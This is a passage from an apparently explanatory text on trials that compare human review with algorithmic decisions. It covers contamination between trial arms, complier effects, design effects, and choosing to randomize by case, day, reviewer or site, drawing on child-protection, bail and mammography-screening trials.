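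Jansen and colleagues measured something like the first comparison, in which the person handles every case from scratch. The slider experiment is closer to the second, because a lender with nothing to add could leave the recommendation unchanged. The arithmetic works only if people know when to accept the model's recommendation, and the slider experiment offers some evidence that they do. Lenders departed further from the recommendation for private companies without social media, the customers for whom their judgement helped.

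The underwriters in one study did worst on complex loans, while the suppliers in the other did best with obscure customers. These cases are difficult for different reasons. A complex auto loan may come with plenty of information that is hard to combine, and a machine is good at combining it. For an obscure business customer, the information isn't in the file, but the supplier may have it from another source. This suggests that an organization should send a case to human review when the reviewer is likely to have information the algorithm lacks, which won't always be when the algorithm's prediction is least certain.

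The underwriters and the suppliers also had different incentives. Both had reasons to accept risk to win business, but a supplier earns money on the goods it sells as well, so a customer who pays late may still be worth having. The auto lender earns money only from the loan, so it loses money if it wins the auction with too low a price.

### Showing a risk score to child-protection workers

Child-protection workers also have information that the algorithm lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The county can't investigate every family, so the team decides for each report whether to send an investigator, and sends one in about 30% of cases.

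The algorithm estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. It relies mainly on the family's past contact with child-protection services and doesn't use the new allegation. The trial randomized whether the team could see the score. Each household was assigned to an arm the first time it came up and stayed in that arm if someone reported the family again. Workers made every decision in both arms, as the judge did in the Dane County bail trial, and they could ignore the score. They recorded the score in their notes for at least 73% of the discussions where it was available.

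The trial included 4,681 children over 17 months. Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, which gave them a measure of harm that didn't depend on the workers' judgement. They combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, substance exposure and avoidable emergency visits, into a harm index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the others.

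The abstract highlights a 21% fall in injury admissions, a drop of about 0.03 admissions per child from 0.17. On its own, this doesn't reach the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.068), nor does any of the six components of the harm index. Grimon and Mills had specified the components in advance but not how to combine them, and a simple count of the relevant visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.100). The share of children with extreme harm, in the top 1% of the index, fell by 60%. That result is statistically much stronger (p = 0.004), but they hadn't planned that test either. All six estimates point towards less harm, so a real benefit seems likely, though its size is quite uncertain.

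The benefit seems to have come from workers choosing better among children with similar scores. The overall investigation rate stayed the same, and workers didn't send more investigators to children with high scores. When workers could see the score, the children they decided not to investigate suffered somewhat less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Siblings, custody and recent changes in the family also came up more often in the discussion notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized the family's history, leaving the team more time to think about the current allegation.

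Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes or a discussion of at least 15 minutes. The auto underwriters did worst on complex loans, but they were working in place of the automated system, whereas the social workers had an algorithm to process the records and could concentrate on what the records left out.

The results on race are more tentative. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children. With the score, the rates were similar. But the sample includes only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison have as few as 23 children. The trial also can't establish whether the score narrowed differences in harm between demographic groups. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result on this point, which Grimon and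 Mills traced to a software error and withdrew.

### Simulating decisions by the algorithm alone

The law didn't allow an algorithm-only arm in the trial, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They took the children whose teams hadn't seen the score, ranked them by score, and supposed that the county investigated the top 30%. Because workers investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at similar rates, the rule's decisions would often differ from theirs. In roughly 21 of every 100 cases, it would skip a child whom workers investigated, and in another 21 it would investigate a child whom they skipped.

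When the rule and the workers agree, the hospital records already contain the outcome. The other two groups require assumptions:

- If the workers investigated and the rule wouldn't have, Grimon and Mills assume that skipping the investigation would have done the child no harm.
- If the rule would have investigated and the workers didn't, they subtract an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm, and they repeat the calculation for a range of benefits.

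Both assumptions favour the algorithm. Under them, the rule can't do worse than workers without the score, because the children it skips lose nothing and the extra children it investigates can only gain. Children still had slightly better outcomes with workers who saw the score than under the simulated rule, unless an investigation reduces harm by at least one standard deviation, which is implausibly large. However, the difference isn't statistically significant. The abstract's claim that people with the algorithm "would outperform" automation is therefore a plausible inference, but the trial doesn't demonstrate it for children's health.

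A second calculation tests whether workers should at least have followed the highest scores more closely. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams didn't investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.070 for the difference). Workers who saw the score were apparently finding most of the high-scoring children who were in danger, so requiring them to investigate every high-scoring child would have added little.

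The simulation is more reliable about which children the county would investigate, because this requires no guesses about health. The rule would have sent investigators to Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than workers without the score did. This may be partly because the algorithm relies on public agency records, which tend to be longer for low-income families.

The algorithm in these comparisons was not designed to decide alone. It has no access to the new allegation, but state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and the score is 1. The agency deliberately limited the algorithm's information, partly so that workers would stay alert to what only they knew. Some of the workers' advantage over the simulated rule therefore comes from this design, and it might be smaller against an algorithm that could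 use the allegation.

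## Contamination between the reviewed and automated arms

Random assignment makes the two arms of a trial alike at the start, but they don't always stay separate. *Contamination* occurs when something intended for one arm reaches or affects cases in the other. One form is *non-compliance*, where a case gets the wrong pathway, such as when a reviewer handles a claim assigned to automated-only processing. The other is *interference*, where a case gets the right pathway but what happens to other cases changes its result. Analysts can detect non-compliance from good records and partly correct for it. Interference is harder to notice because every case appears to have followed its assignment.

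### How cases end up on the wrong pathway

Routine events can lead a person to handle a case assigned to the automated-only arm. A claimant complains, and someone opens the file before the decision takes effect. The software can't read a scanned payslip and passes the claim to a clerk. A safety rule stops any decision that would end a family's only income until a person approves it. Few offices would want to switch off these protections for a trial, and the law may require some of them.

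The usual problem in the review arm is a heavy workload. A reviewer with a backlog can approve forty claims in ten minutes without reading any of them, and the system will still record forty reviews. Sometimes the assigned check never happens, as with some of the tax audits in a trial in Senegal.

The office should decide how to treat appeals before the trial starts. If it would keep its appeals process after dropping human review, appeals against decisions already in force are part of the automated-only pathway and don't count as contamination. But the office must measure errors at the same stage in both arms, either before or after appeals.

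Non-compliance can be substantial. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles on mental-health trials, found that typically about one in eight people in the control arm received the treatment under test. In three trials of blood-glucose monitoring discussed in *The value of episodic, intensive blood glucose monitoring in non-insulin treated persons*, only 48%, 38.5% and 65% of patients did all the prescribed testing.

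For each case, the log should contain the assigned arm, whether a person opened the file before the decision took effect, which documents they opened and for how long, and why the case changed pathway if it did. A box marked "reviewed" is not enough, because a reviewer can tick it without reading anything.

### How non-compliance dilutes the effect

Suppose review lowers the error rate by the same amount on average in whichever group of cases receives it. Each arm then benefits in proportion to the share of its cases that people review, and the difference between the arms is

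$$\text{intention-to-treat effect}=\text{effect of review}\times(\text{share reviewed in review arm}-\text{share reviewed in automated arm})$$

Team A in the earlier example reduced errors by 0.72 percentage points when it reviewed every case. If people review 90% of the cases in the review arm and 15% of those in the automated arm, the trial will find an effect of

$$0.72\times(0.90-0.15)=0.54$$

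percentage points. A smaller effect also takes a larger trial to detect. The number of cases needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so losing a quarter of the effect means that the trial needs about 78% more cases.

Real dilution is often worse than this because the cases that reach review are not a random 15%. Claimants complain about decisions that look wrong, and safety rules stop decisions that look dangerous. In an invented version, half of the algorithm's errors are among the claims reviewed in either arm, and Team A still corrects 30% of wrong outputs and spoils 0.5% of correct ones.

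| Claims, per 10,000 | Number | Wrong outputs | Net errors removed if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed in either arm | 1,500 | 200 | 54 |
| Reviewed only if assigned to review | 7,500 | 180 | 17 |
| Reviewed in neither arm | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |

People still review 90% of one arm and 15% of the other, and reviewing everything would still remove 72 errors. But the arms differ only in how they treat the 7,500 claims in the middle row, so the review arm has just 17 fewer errors per 10,000 claims, a difference of 0.17 percentage points. Complaints have already brought most of the benefit of review to the automated arm. If the office would handle complaints the same way after the trial, 0.17 points is a fair estimate of what it would gain by also assigning the other claims to review, though that figure understates what reviewers contribute overall.

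### Estimating the effect on cases that followed their assignment

Analysts can undo some of the dilution by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in shares. In the first example, 0.54 divided by 0.75 gives 0.72. Statisticians call the result the *complier average causal effect*, where a complier is a case that people would review if and only if the trial assigned it to review. In the table, compliers are the 7,500 claims in the middle row. Dividing 0.17 by 0.75 gives about 0.23 points, the correct effect for those claims. This differs from 0.72 because it excludes the claims that attract complaints, which are not compliers and benefit far more from review.

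The division is valid only under some assumptions besides random assignment:

- Assignment changes the result only by changing whether a person reviews the case. This fails if claims in the review arm wait two weeks in a queue and then go out unread, since the wait may itself do harm.
- No case does the opposite of its assignment. A claimant might complain about an automated refusal and get a proper review, while in the review arm a hurried reviewer would have approved the same refusal unread.
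- The shares reviewed in the two arms really differ. If they are nearly equal, the analyst divides by a number close to zero and small chance differences become enormous.
- Cases don't interfere with one another.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a similar ratio for trials where a person decides in both arms. They divide the effect of showing recommendations on outcomes by its effect on how often people's decisions match the recommendations. The ratio estimates whether following the algorithm improves outcomes when it changes people's decisions. It assumes that seeing a recommendation never pushes anyone towards the opposite decision, which may not hold for reviewers who distrust the software.

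A *per-protocol analysis*, which drops every case that didn't follow its assignment and compares the rest, can make review look harmful when it helps. In the example above, the automated arm would keep the 8,500 claims that nobody reviewed, which contain 200 errors (2.4%). The review arm would keep its 9,000 reviewed claims, which still contain about 309 errors after review (3.4%). Review appears to raise the error rate by about one percentage point, although it removed more errors than it introduced in every row of the table. This happens because the analysis drops the claims that attract complaints from the automated arm but keeps them in the review arm.

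*Estimating Complier Average Causal Effects for Clustered RCTs* (2022) describes the general problem. Researchers usually learn who received a service only after randomization, so the recipients in one arm may differ in number and characteristics from those in the other.

### When reviewers have more time than usual

Even with perfect compliance, a trial can mislead an organization that wants to know what would happen if it reviewed every case. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and has 1,000 hours of staff time to review them. During the trial, half of the claims are processed automatically, so reviewers can spend 12 minutes on each of the others. If the office then reviews every claim with the same staff, they will have only 6 minutes per claim, so the trial will probably overstate the effect of full review. The trial would be a fair guide if the office planned to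 keep reviewing only half its claims, or to double its review staff.

Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, model this problem as a queue. They study health programmes in which staff contact patients who stop taking their medicine. If the number of staff stays fixed, the measured effect starts to shrink once enrolment passes a threshold, because patients wait longer for help. Adding patients therefore makes a real effect easier to detect at first but eventually harder.

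One of Boutilier and colleagues' examples is a trial with heart-attack survivors that found no effect on whether people took their medicine or returned to hospital. A later analysis of the data found that patients who got help quickly were more likely to start taking their medicine again. This evidence is suggestive at best, since patients who were easy to help may also have been easy to reach. But it illustrates why Boutilier and colleagues want trial reports to include the level of service that staff actually provided. For human review, that means minutes per case, cases per reviewer and waiting times, both during the trial and in the months before it.

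### When both arms share a queue

The arms may compete for the same staff even if reviewers never touch an automated case. Claimants in both arms phone the same help desk, and the same payments team corrects their bank details. If reviewing takes people away from those jobs, the trial itself will delay automated claims and make review look better than it is. *Negative Spillover* (Mann, 2023) identifies four conditions for this problem in clinical trials: the arms share a resource, the resource is scarce, the intervention changes how much of it people use, and its availability affects the outcome. Hiding the assignment from patients and clinicians doesn't prevent the problem.

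One of Mann's examples is a trial of a machine-learning alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive-care patients with the extra alarm had less than half the death rate of patients with only the usual detection system. The alarms could have caused some of that difference by drawing clinicians away from the other patients. Mann doesn't claim to know that this happened.

Contamination can also bias the trial against review. If automated refusals produce many complaints and the reviewers have to answer them, reviewed claims wait longer and review looks worse. Or review may prevent errors that would have overloaded the help desk, so claims in both arms move faster and the trial understates the benefit of review.

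Mann suggests comparing the usual-care arm with its own results before the trial. In a trial of inducing labour at 39 weeks, investigators used earlier rates to predict that 3.5% of births in the usual-care group would involve serious complications, but 5.4% did. Women in the induction group spent 45% longer in the labour ward, which may have left staff with less time for the usual-care group. An organization can make this check only for the pathway it already used, so an office that has always reviewed its claims has no earlier results for automated-only processing. It can still log staff hours and queue lengths for each arm, and it can split the help desk in advance, giving each arm staff in proportion to its claims.

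### When people carry lessons between arms

Professionals who work in both arms can't easily avoid applying in one what they learned in the other. The scoping review of mental-health trials lists clinicians who treat both arms, and conversations between the arms, as the main sources of contamination. Many researchers therefore randomize whole clinics or offices. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* notes that this requires more participants and raises the risk of bias.

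Human review can improve the automated-only arm through the software both arms share. For example, a reviewer notices that the algorithm misreads a certain form and tells the engineers, who fix it for both arms. The trial then understates the value of review. The safest course is to freeze the algorithm and its rules during the trial, apart from fixes needed for safety. A dated log of every change lets the analyst check whether errors in the automated arm fell after a fix.

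Where a person decides every case in both arms, as in the Dane County bail trial, contamination comes from that person's habits. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who sees a recommendation in half of her cases may treat it differently from a judge who sees one in every case. If so, a trial that randomizes by case measures the effect of occasional advice, but the court wants to know the effect of providing it in every case.

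In their model, the judge has a decision she would make by herself. When the recommendation differs from it, she follows the recommendation with some probability, which depends on what she has seen so far. Raji and Liu consider three ways this could work:

- *Exposure*: she follows recommendations more readily as the share of her cases that come with one rises.
- *Limited capacity*: she follows them less readily as she sees more high-risk predictions, because she can act on only so many.
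- *Low trust*: she follows them less readily as she sees more mistakes.

Under any of these, two identical cases with identical printouts can end differently depending on which earlier cases came with a printout. The analyses of the bail trial assume that this doesn't happen, as trial analyses usually do.

The direction of the bias depends on the mechanism. Suppose the formula, if the judge always obeyed it, would raise the detention rate by 10 points. With no history, she would follow it in half of their disagreements. Let a change from 0% to 100% in the relevant share move that probability by 40 points, and let half of the predictions be high-risk and a quarter of them wrong. Raji and Liu's formulas then give these effects on the detention rate:

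| Mechanism | Measured when half of her cases have a recommendation | Actual effect when all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 7 points | 9 points |
| Limited capacity | 4 points | 3 points |
| Low trust | 4.5 points | 4 points |

Case-by-case randomization understates the full effect under exposure and overstates it under limited capacity and low trust. All of these may affect a real judge at once, and the biases could then partly cancel.

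Imai and colleagues tested the Dane County data for spillover between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu explain that this isn't very reassuring, because the test reshuffles the order in which the judge sees cases with and without a recommendation but keeps the overall share the same. After enough cases, the share she has seen settles near one half in any order, and her willingness to follow the advice settles too. The test can therefore detect an effect of the last few cases, but not the effect of seeing recommendations in half her cases for months. Detecting that would require judges who see recommendations in different shares of their cases.

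Raji and Liu also rerun the Dane County data with simulated judges. Distributing the cases with recommendations differently among the judges changes the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These numbers illustrate the model and aren't evidence of how real judges behave. The simulation treats the actual judge's decisions as those she would have made unaided, even when she had seen the recommendation. The low-trust mechanism also depends on judges learning quickly whether the formula was right, which Raji and Liu acknowledge doesn't happen in bail decisions.

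Wang and Baiocchi extend the argument from people's decisions to their accuracy. Suppose a long trial shows recommendations in half of the cases, from an algorithm that is right 90% of the time. If constant exposure would make people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with the algorithm, whether it is right or wrong, their formula implies that the trial understates the gain in correct decisions by 8 points. Their model assumes that people are no better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes than its correct answers, so agreeing with it more often helps them, even if it increases *automation bias*, a reviewer's tendency to accept an algorithm's output when it is wrong. For skilled reviewers, growing automation bias could easily make the trial overstate the gain. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi collected examined whether effects changed with repeated exposure.

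In a trial with a true automated-only arm, reviewers never see the automated cases, so they handle fewer cases than they would under full review, though each still comes with the algorithm's output. Someone who stops reading warnings carefully after the fiftieth of the day may never reach fifty during the trial, which would make review look better than it would be at full scale. Researchers can check for declining attention by logging how often reviewers override the algorithm, by hour of the day and week of the trial. A falling rate isn't proof, though, because the cases may have become easier.

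### When the algorithm learns from the reviewers

Many organizations periodically retrain their algorithms on recent decisions. If the training data include reviewers' corrections, the new version may make fewer mistakes in both arms. The automated arm then benefits from review that would not exist if the organization went fully automated, so the trial understates the value of review. If reviewers introduce many errors, retraining spreads those errors to the automated arm, which then performs worse than it would without any review.

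*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) analyses the same problem in recommendation systems. Suppose a video platform tests a ranking rule that favours long videos. Users in the test group watch more of them, and the platform retrains a shared model on viewing data from both groups. The model's predictions then change for both groups, so neither experiences what it would if the whole platform used one rule. Si proposes estimating how likely each data point is to come from either arm, then weighting the training data to resemble data from a single arm. This reduced the bias in simulations, but it depends on estimating the weights accurately.

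More simply, a benefits office can postpone retraining until the trial ends, or keep two versions of the algorithm and train each only on data from its own arm. If it has already retrained a shared version, it can run the original alongside it on later claims, without acting on the original's output. Fully checking a random sample of the claims where the two versions disagree will show how much the automated arm gained or lost from the retraining.

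## Choosing whether to randomize cases, days, reviewers or sites

The *unit of randomization* is the case, day, reviewer or site that a trial randomly assigns to an arm. Larger units usually reduce contamination between arms, but they leave a trial with fewer independent comparisons. Two very large breast-screening trials use different units. EDITH, in the UK, randomizes clinic days, while PRISM, in the United States, randomizes single examinations. A person reads every image in both trials, so neither has an automated-only arm.

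### The cost of grouping cases

Cases in the same group tend to resemble one another. Claims that one reviewer handles all reflect her habits, and mammograms from one clinic day come from the same machine and often the same neighbourhood. If a trial assigns the whole group to one arm, each extra case from that group adds less information than a case from a new group would. The *design effect* measures the loss:

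$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases in each group, and $\rho$ is the *intracluster correlation*, the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between groups. If $\rho$ is 0, cases in the same group are no more alike than cases in different groups, and if it is 1, every case in a group has the same outcome. A trial with a design effect of 2 needs twice as many cases as one that randomizes them individually.

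Even a $\rho$ of 0.001 can matter when each cluster contains many cases. If reviewers get 5% of decisions wrong on average, this $\rho$ means their individual error rates have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With clinic days of 50 cases, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.001, or about 1.05. With reviewers who handle 5,000 cases each, it is 1 + 4,999 × 0.001, or about 6.0. The table applies the same assumed $\rho$ to a trial with 100,000 cases.

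| Unit | Cases per unit | Number of units | Design effect | Equivalent number of individually randomized cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Day | 50 | 2,000 | 1.05 | 95,300 |
| Reviewer | 5,000 | 20 | 6.0 | 16,700 |
| Site | 50,000 | 2 | 51 | 2,000 |

$\rho$ depends on the unit and the outcome, so an organization should estimate it from its own records. Radiologists, for example, can differ a lot in how often they recall women. If they recall 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between radiologists, $\rho$ is 0.01. With 5,000 readings per radiologist, the design effect is then about 51.

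The analysis also has to account for the grouping. If an analyst treats the 100,000 cases handled by 20 reviewers as independent, the confidence interval will be less than half as wide as it should be.

### Randomizing cases

Case-level randomization estimates the effect of changing one case's pathway while other cases remain split between human review and automated-only processing. It gives the most precision for a given number of cases but does the least to prevent contamination. It's the natural choice when one case's pathway has little effect on other cases, or when the organization can block contamination another way.

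PRISM randomizes individual examinations, with an equal chance that the AI tool is on or off for each one. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* describes it as a trial of whether AI can help radiologists read mammograms more accurately. The trial began in October 2025 and has a target of 400,000 examinations at six American health systems. In both arms, one radiologist reads each examination, so PRISM measures the effect of giving a radiologist the software.

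When the tool is on, the radiologist first sees a one-page report. According to the copy of the trial's registry record at Syfrah (2025), the report rates the whole examination as elevated, intermediate or low risk. It also marks suspicious areas and scores each from 1 to 100. The radiologist can hide the marks and ignore the scores. The main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate.

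ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the investigators' description of how examinations are assigned. An automated system assigns each examination within minutes of the technologist taking the images, so the staff who schedule appointments can't know which women will get the AI tool. Whether the file includes the AI report is settled before any radiologist opens it, so nobody can add the report later to an examination that seems difficult.

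Radiologists also can't sort or filter their reading lists by AI score or by whether an examination has an AI report. If they could, one might save the AI-assisted examinations for the end of a tiring day, and another might leave the unassisted ones to a colleague. The two arms would then differ in who read the images and when, despite proper randomization.

In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 119 radiologists chose whether to use AI support. The researchers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group. This difference may well reflect a real benefit, but it could also partly reflect which radiologists used the software and which examinations they used it for. PRISM's automatic assignment rules out the second explanation.

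### What PRISM gains when each radiologist reads in both arms

Radiologists differ in skill and caution, and PRISM's design largely removes these differences from the comparison. In an invented example, one radiologist recalls 120 women per 1,000 without the software and 110 with it, while a less cautious colleague recalls 80 without it and 70 with it. The software reduces recalls by 10 per 1,000 for both. If only one of them were randomly assigned the software, the trial would show either an increase of 30 or a reduction of 50, depending on which one was chosen. If both read in both arms, each would be compared with herself, and the trial would show the reduction of 10.

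For the same reason, the simple design effect formula for reviewers doesn't apply to PRISM. It assumes that all of a radiologist's examinations are in one arm. When they are split evenly between the arms, her general tendency to recall women cancels out, and only differences in how much the software helps each radiologist add uncertainty.

The investigators also want to measure how radiologists' use of the tool changes with experience. Because each radiologist reads many examinations with and without it throughout the trial, they can compare the two month by month. If her detection rate rises in both arms, something other than the software has probably changed. If it rises only with the software, she may be learning to use it. (She may also carry lessons from one arm to the other, which would make the gap look smaller.)

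The investigators decided against randomizing by facility because some radiologists read examinations from several facilities on the same day, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva. These radiologists would still have switched between arms, so the trial would have lost precision without keeping the arms separate. Randomizing larger units limits contamination only if the people who could cause it each work within a single unit.

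PRISM randomizes women again if they return in the second year, so it measures the effect of using AI on one examination. It can't fully measure the effect of having mammograms read with AI every year, because many women will have had one examination read with AI and one without. The child-protection trial in Colorado instead kept each household in its original arm if someone reported the family again, which suits a process whose effects build up over several contacts.

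PRISM may also have the problem that Raji and Liu raise about judges, because radiologists see the AI report for only about half of their examinations.

### Randomizing days

Randomizing days estimates the effect of running a pathway for a whole day. It prevents contamination that starts and ends within the day, such as cases competing for a place in the queue or a reviewer switching between two ways of working. The loss of precision is small if each day has few cases.

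A trial of chest X-rays in England shows why days can be a better unit than cases. Software checked X-rays requested by family doctors for abnormalities. On randomly chosen days at each site, it also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report on them sooner. According to ReachMD, the trial included 45,987 X-rays on days with alerts and 47,339 on days without, at five NHS trusts. In both arms, the software's marks appeared on the images and people reported on every X-ray, so the trial tested only the change in priority.

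Moving one X-ray to the front of a queue delays the others. If the trial had randomized individual X-rays, those with alerts could have moved ahead of those without, and the delay to the second group would have made the alerts look more useful than they were. Turning the alerts on for everyone on a given day let the trial measure the effect of reordering the whole queue. The alerts had no significant effect on the time to a CT scan or to a lung cancer diagnosis, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*.

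Randomizing days can also keep reviewers from having more time per claim than usual. When an office reviews every claim on some days and none on others, reviewers face a normal load on review days. This works only if they finish each day's claims that day, because leaving half of Monday's claims for an automated-only Tuesday would give them extra time for each one.

A trial that compares days should assign them by chance, give each arm its share of Mondays and Fridays, and keep the schedule from staff who book appointments or release files until each day begins. Comparing "AI on" and "AI off" periods doesn't guarantee these safeguards. ISRCTN's *Prospective clinical evaluation of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2026) describes a set of NHS studies that compare such periods, with randomization optional in each study. If managers choose the periods, the software might be on mainly in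 quiet months.

Randomizing by day does little to address lasting changes in reviewers. A reviewer who learns something from the algorithm on Monday will still know it on Tuesday, whichever arm Tuesday is assigned to.

### How EDITH randomizes clinic days

EDITH plans to include about 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms. Every centre runs all three, and chance assigns its clinic days to them in equal proportions:

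- *Double reading.* Two experts read the images without AI, as in ordinary screening.
- *AI in place of the second reader.* One expert reads the images, and then the software looks for cancers the expert may have missed.
- *AI triage.* The software rates the images first. One expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer, and two read those with a high likelihood. The experts can see the software's rating.

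If the readers disagree, or an expert disagrees with the software, a third expert or a panel decides whether to recall the woman. In the triage arm, images with a very high score always go to this step. At least one person reads every image in all three arms, so EDITH can show whether a programme needs a second human reader for every woman, but not what would happen if the software read the images alone.

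The entry doesn't explain why the investigators chose clinic days. One likely advantage is that staff can handle all of a day's images the same way, which is simpler than running three reading procedures side by side. Because each centre has days in every arm, differences between centres in equipment, staff and patients also mostly cancel out.

Suppose double reading finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, an AI pathway finds 6, and detection rates vary between centres with a standard deviation of 1 per 1,000. If a trial randomized clinic days, with about 50 women per day, 220,000 women in each arm and a design effect of 1.05, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 0.45 per 1,000. If it instead randomized whole centres, ten to each arm, the margin would be about 1 per 1,000, as large as the difference itself.

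EDITH's investigators consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women clinically meaningful, a figure they chose to match the difference in Sweden's MASAI trial. They compare each AI arm separately with double reading. They test cancer detection for superiority, meaning that the AI arm has to do better than double reading, and recall for non-inferiority, with a margin of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women.

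A superiority trial normally tests whether the difference could be zero, but here the null hypothesis is that the difference is smaller than 1 per 1,000. Under a strict reading, and with the assumptions above, the observed gain would have to be at least about 1.45 per 1,000 for the trial to succeed, so the trial would usually fail if the true gain were exactly 1. The investigators may mean only that they sized the trial to detect a difference of 1, and a published analysis plan should make this clear.

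The recall margin is also fairly strict. If centres recall 40 women per 1,000, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 per 1,000, so an AI pathway would pass only if the observed increase in recalls were no more than about 0.8 per 1,000.

The investigators will use *hierarchical models*, which account for the grouping of women into clinic days and clinic days into centres. They estimate how much outcomes vary at each level, so two women screened on the same day don't count as fully independent evidence. The analysis is by intention to treat, so women whose mammograms the software can't read, including some with breast implants, still count in the arm they were randomly assigned to, although two experts read their images as usual.

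The first results will cover detection and recall, before data on interval cancers are available. Detection alone can't show whether dropping the second reader is safe, because extra cancers found on some images could offset cancers missed on others. The final analysis will come after the women's next round of screening or more than three years of follow-up.

### Two levels of randomization in EDITH

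EDITH also randomizes by site, assigning each centre one AI product at random. In a statement quoted in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick, one of the universities leading the trial, said the team had tested four systems and would use them. If four products are spread evenly across 30 centres, each will be used at only seven or eight.

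The comparison between pathways therefore uses thousands of clinic days, whereas a comparison between products would use only a few centres for each. If one product's centres detect more cancers, the reason may be better radiologists or an older population rather than the product. The investigators plan to compare the products near the end of the trial, in a retrospective study of its mammograms. This will show how accurate each product is, but it can't show how radiologists would have responded to each one.

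Radiologists can still apply what they learn in one of EDITH's arms to the others, since those at each centre work in all three. When a centre joins, according to a University of Warwick leaflet (2026), two experts first read the images as usual for a short period but may also consider the AI result. This practice should reduce the effect of unfamiliarity in the AI arms, but it also means that readers in the double-reading arm have already worked with AI and may have learned from it.

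Recruitment has begun. The registry entry gave 1 May 2026 as the planned start, but CNA reported the launch on 23 November. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* names Cambridge University Hospitals as the first of 30 sites. NHS England expects women to take part over the next three years, so recruitment may continue past November 2028, the closing date in the registry.

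### Randomizing reviewers

Randomizing reviewers estimates the effect of giving each reviewer the same pathway for all of her cases. It is the best of the four units for studying habits, because a reviewer who sees an algorithm's output on every case can develop the trust, shortcuts or fatigue that she would have after a full rollout. It also stops her from applying what she learned in one arm to the other, although she can still hear about the other arm from colleagues.

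The trade-credit experiment worked in a similar way, since each lender had the slider either for all of its customers or for none.

Randomizing reviewers needs some adaptation in a trial of human review against automated-only processing, because the automated-only arm has no reviewers. If each caseworker has her own list of claimants, researchers can randomly assign some caseworkers to review their lists and send the other caseworkers' lists straight through the software. If all claims enter a common pool, randomizing reviewers makes sense only for comparing different kinds of review. For example, some reviewers could see the algorithm's output immediately, and others only after recording a first opinion.

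Randomizing reviewers greatly reduces precision when each reviewer handles many cases. At the assumed $\rho$ of 0.001, increasing the load of 20 reviewers from 5,000 to 10,000 cases each doubles the size of the trial but adds only about 9% to the equivalent number of individually randomized cases. Doubling the number of reviewers instead would double that equivalent number. An organization with few reviewers can recover some precision by using earlier records to pair reviewers with similar error rates, then randomizing within each pair.

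Randomizing reviewers is a good choice when their habits are central to the question and the organization has dozens of reviewers, but a poor one when only three people do the job.

### Randomizing sites, and why a handful is too few

Site-level randomization estimates what happens when a whole office or hospital adopts a pathway, including changes to its queues, its help desk and how its staff train one another. It prevents more contamination than randomizing any smaller unit, as long as staff and cases don't move between sites. It suits an organization that has many sites when these shared effects are too important to ignore.

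A few sites are not enough, even if each handles millions of cases. As the number of cases per site, $m$, grows, the information from one site approaches that from $1/\rho$ individually randomized cases. If $\rho$ is 0.001, this limit is 1,000 cases per site, so four sites can never provide more information than 4,000 individually randomized cases. Extra cases make the estimate of each site's error rate more precise, but they don't help separate the effect of human review from differences that already existed between the sites.

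Counting the possible assignments leads to the same conclusion. There are six ways to choose two of four offices for human review. If review has no effect, there is still a 1 in 6 probability that the two reviewed offices will have the lowest error rates, which is the most favourable result for review that the trial could produce. With six offices, three in each arm, the probability is 1 in 20. With eight, four in each arm, it is 1 in 70. That result would be more convincing, but review would have to help enough for all four reviewed offices to have lower error rates than the other four.

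Having few sites also makes it hard to estimate how much sites differ, which the analyst needs to know to calculate a confidence interval. With one site in each arm, this is impossible because any difference between the arms is also a difference between the two sites. Comparing each site with its own earlier results helps, and so does having every site use both pathways at different times.

### How to choose

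An organization can work through the choice in this order:

1. Write down the decision that the trial should inform. "Should we stop reviewing claims?" needs a different trial from "Does the software's report help with this image?"
2. List how a case in one arm could affect cases in the other, with help from the people who do the work. They will know who covers for whom and where files wait.
3. Choose the smallest unit that contains the serious items on the list.
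4. Estimate $\rho$ from past records, calculate the design effect, and count the units in each arm.

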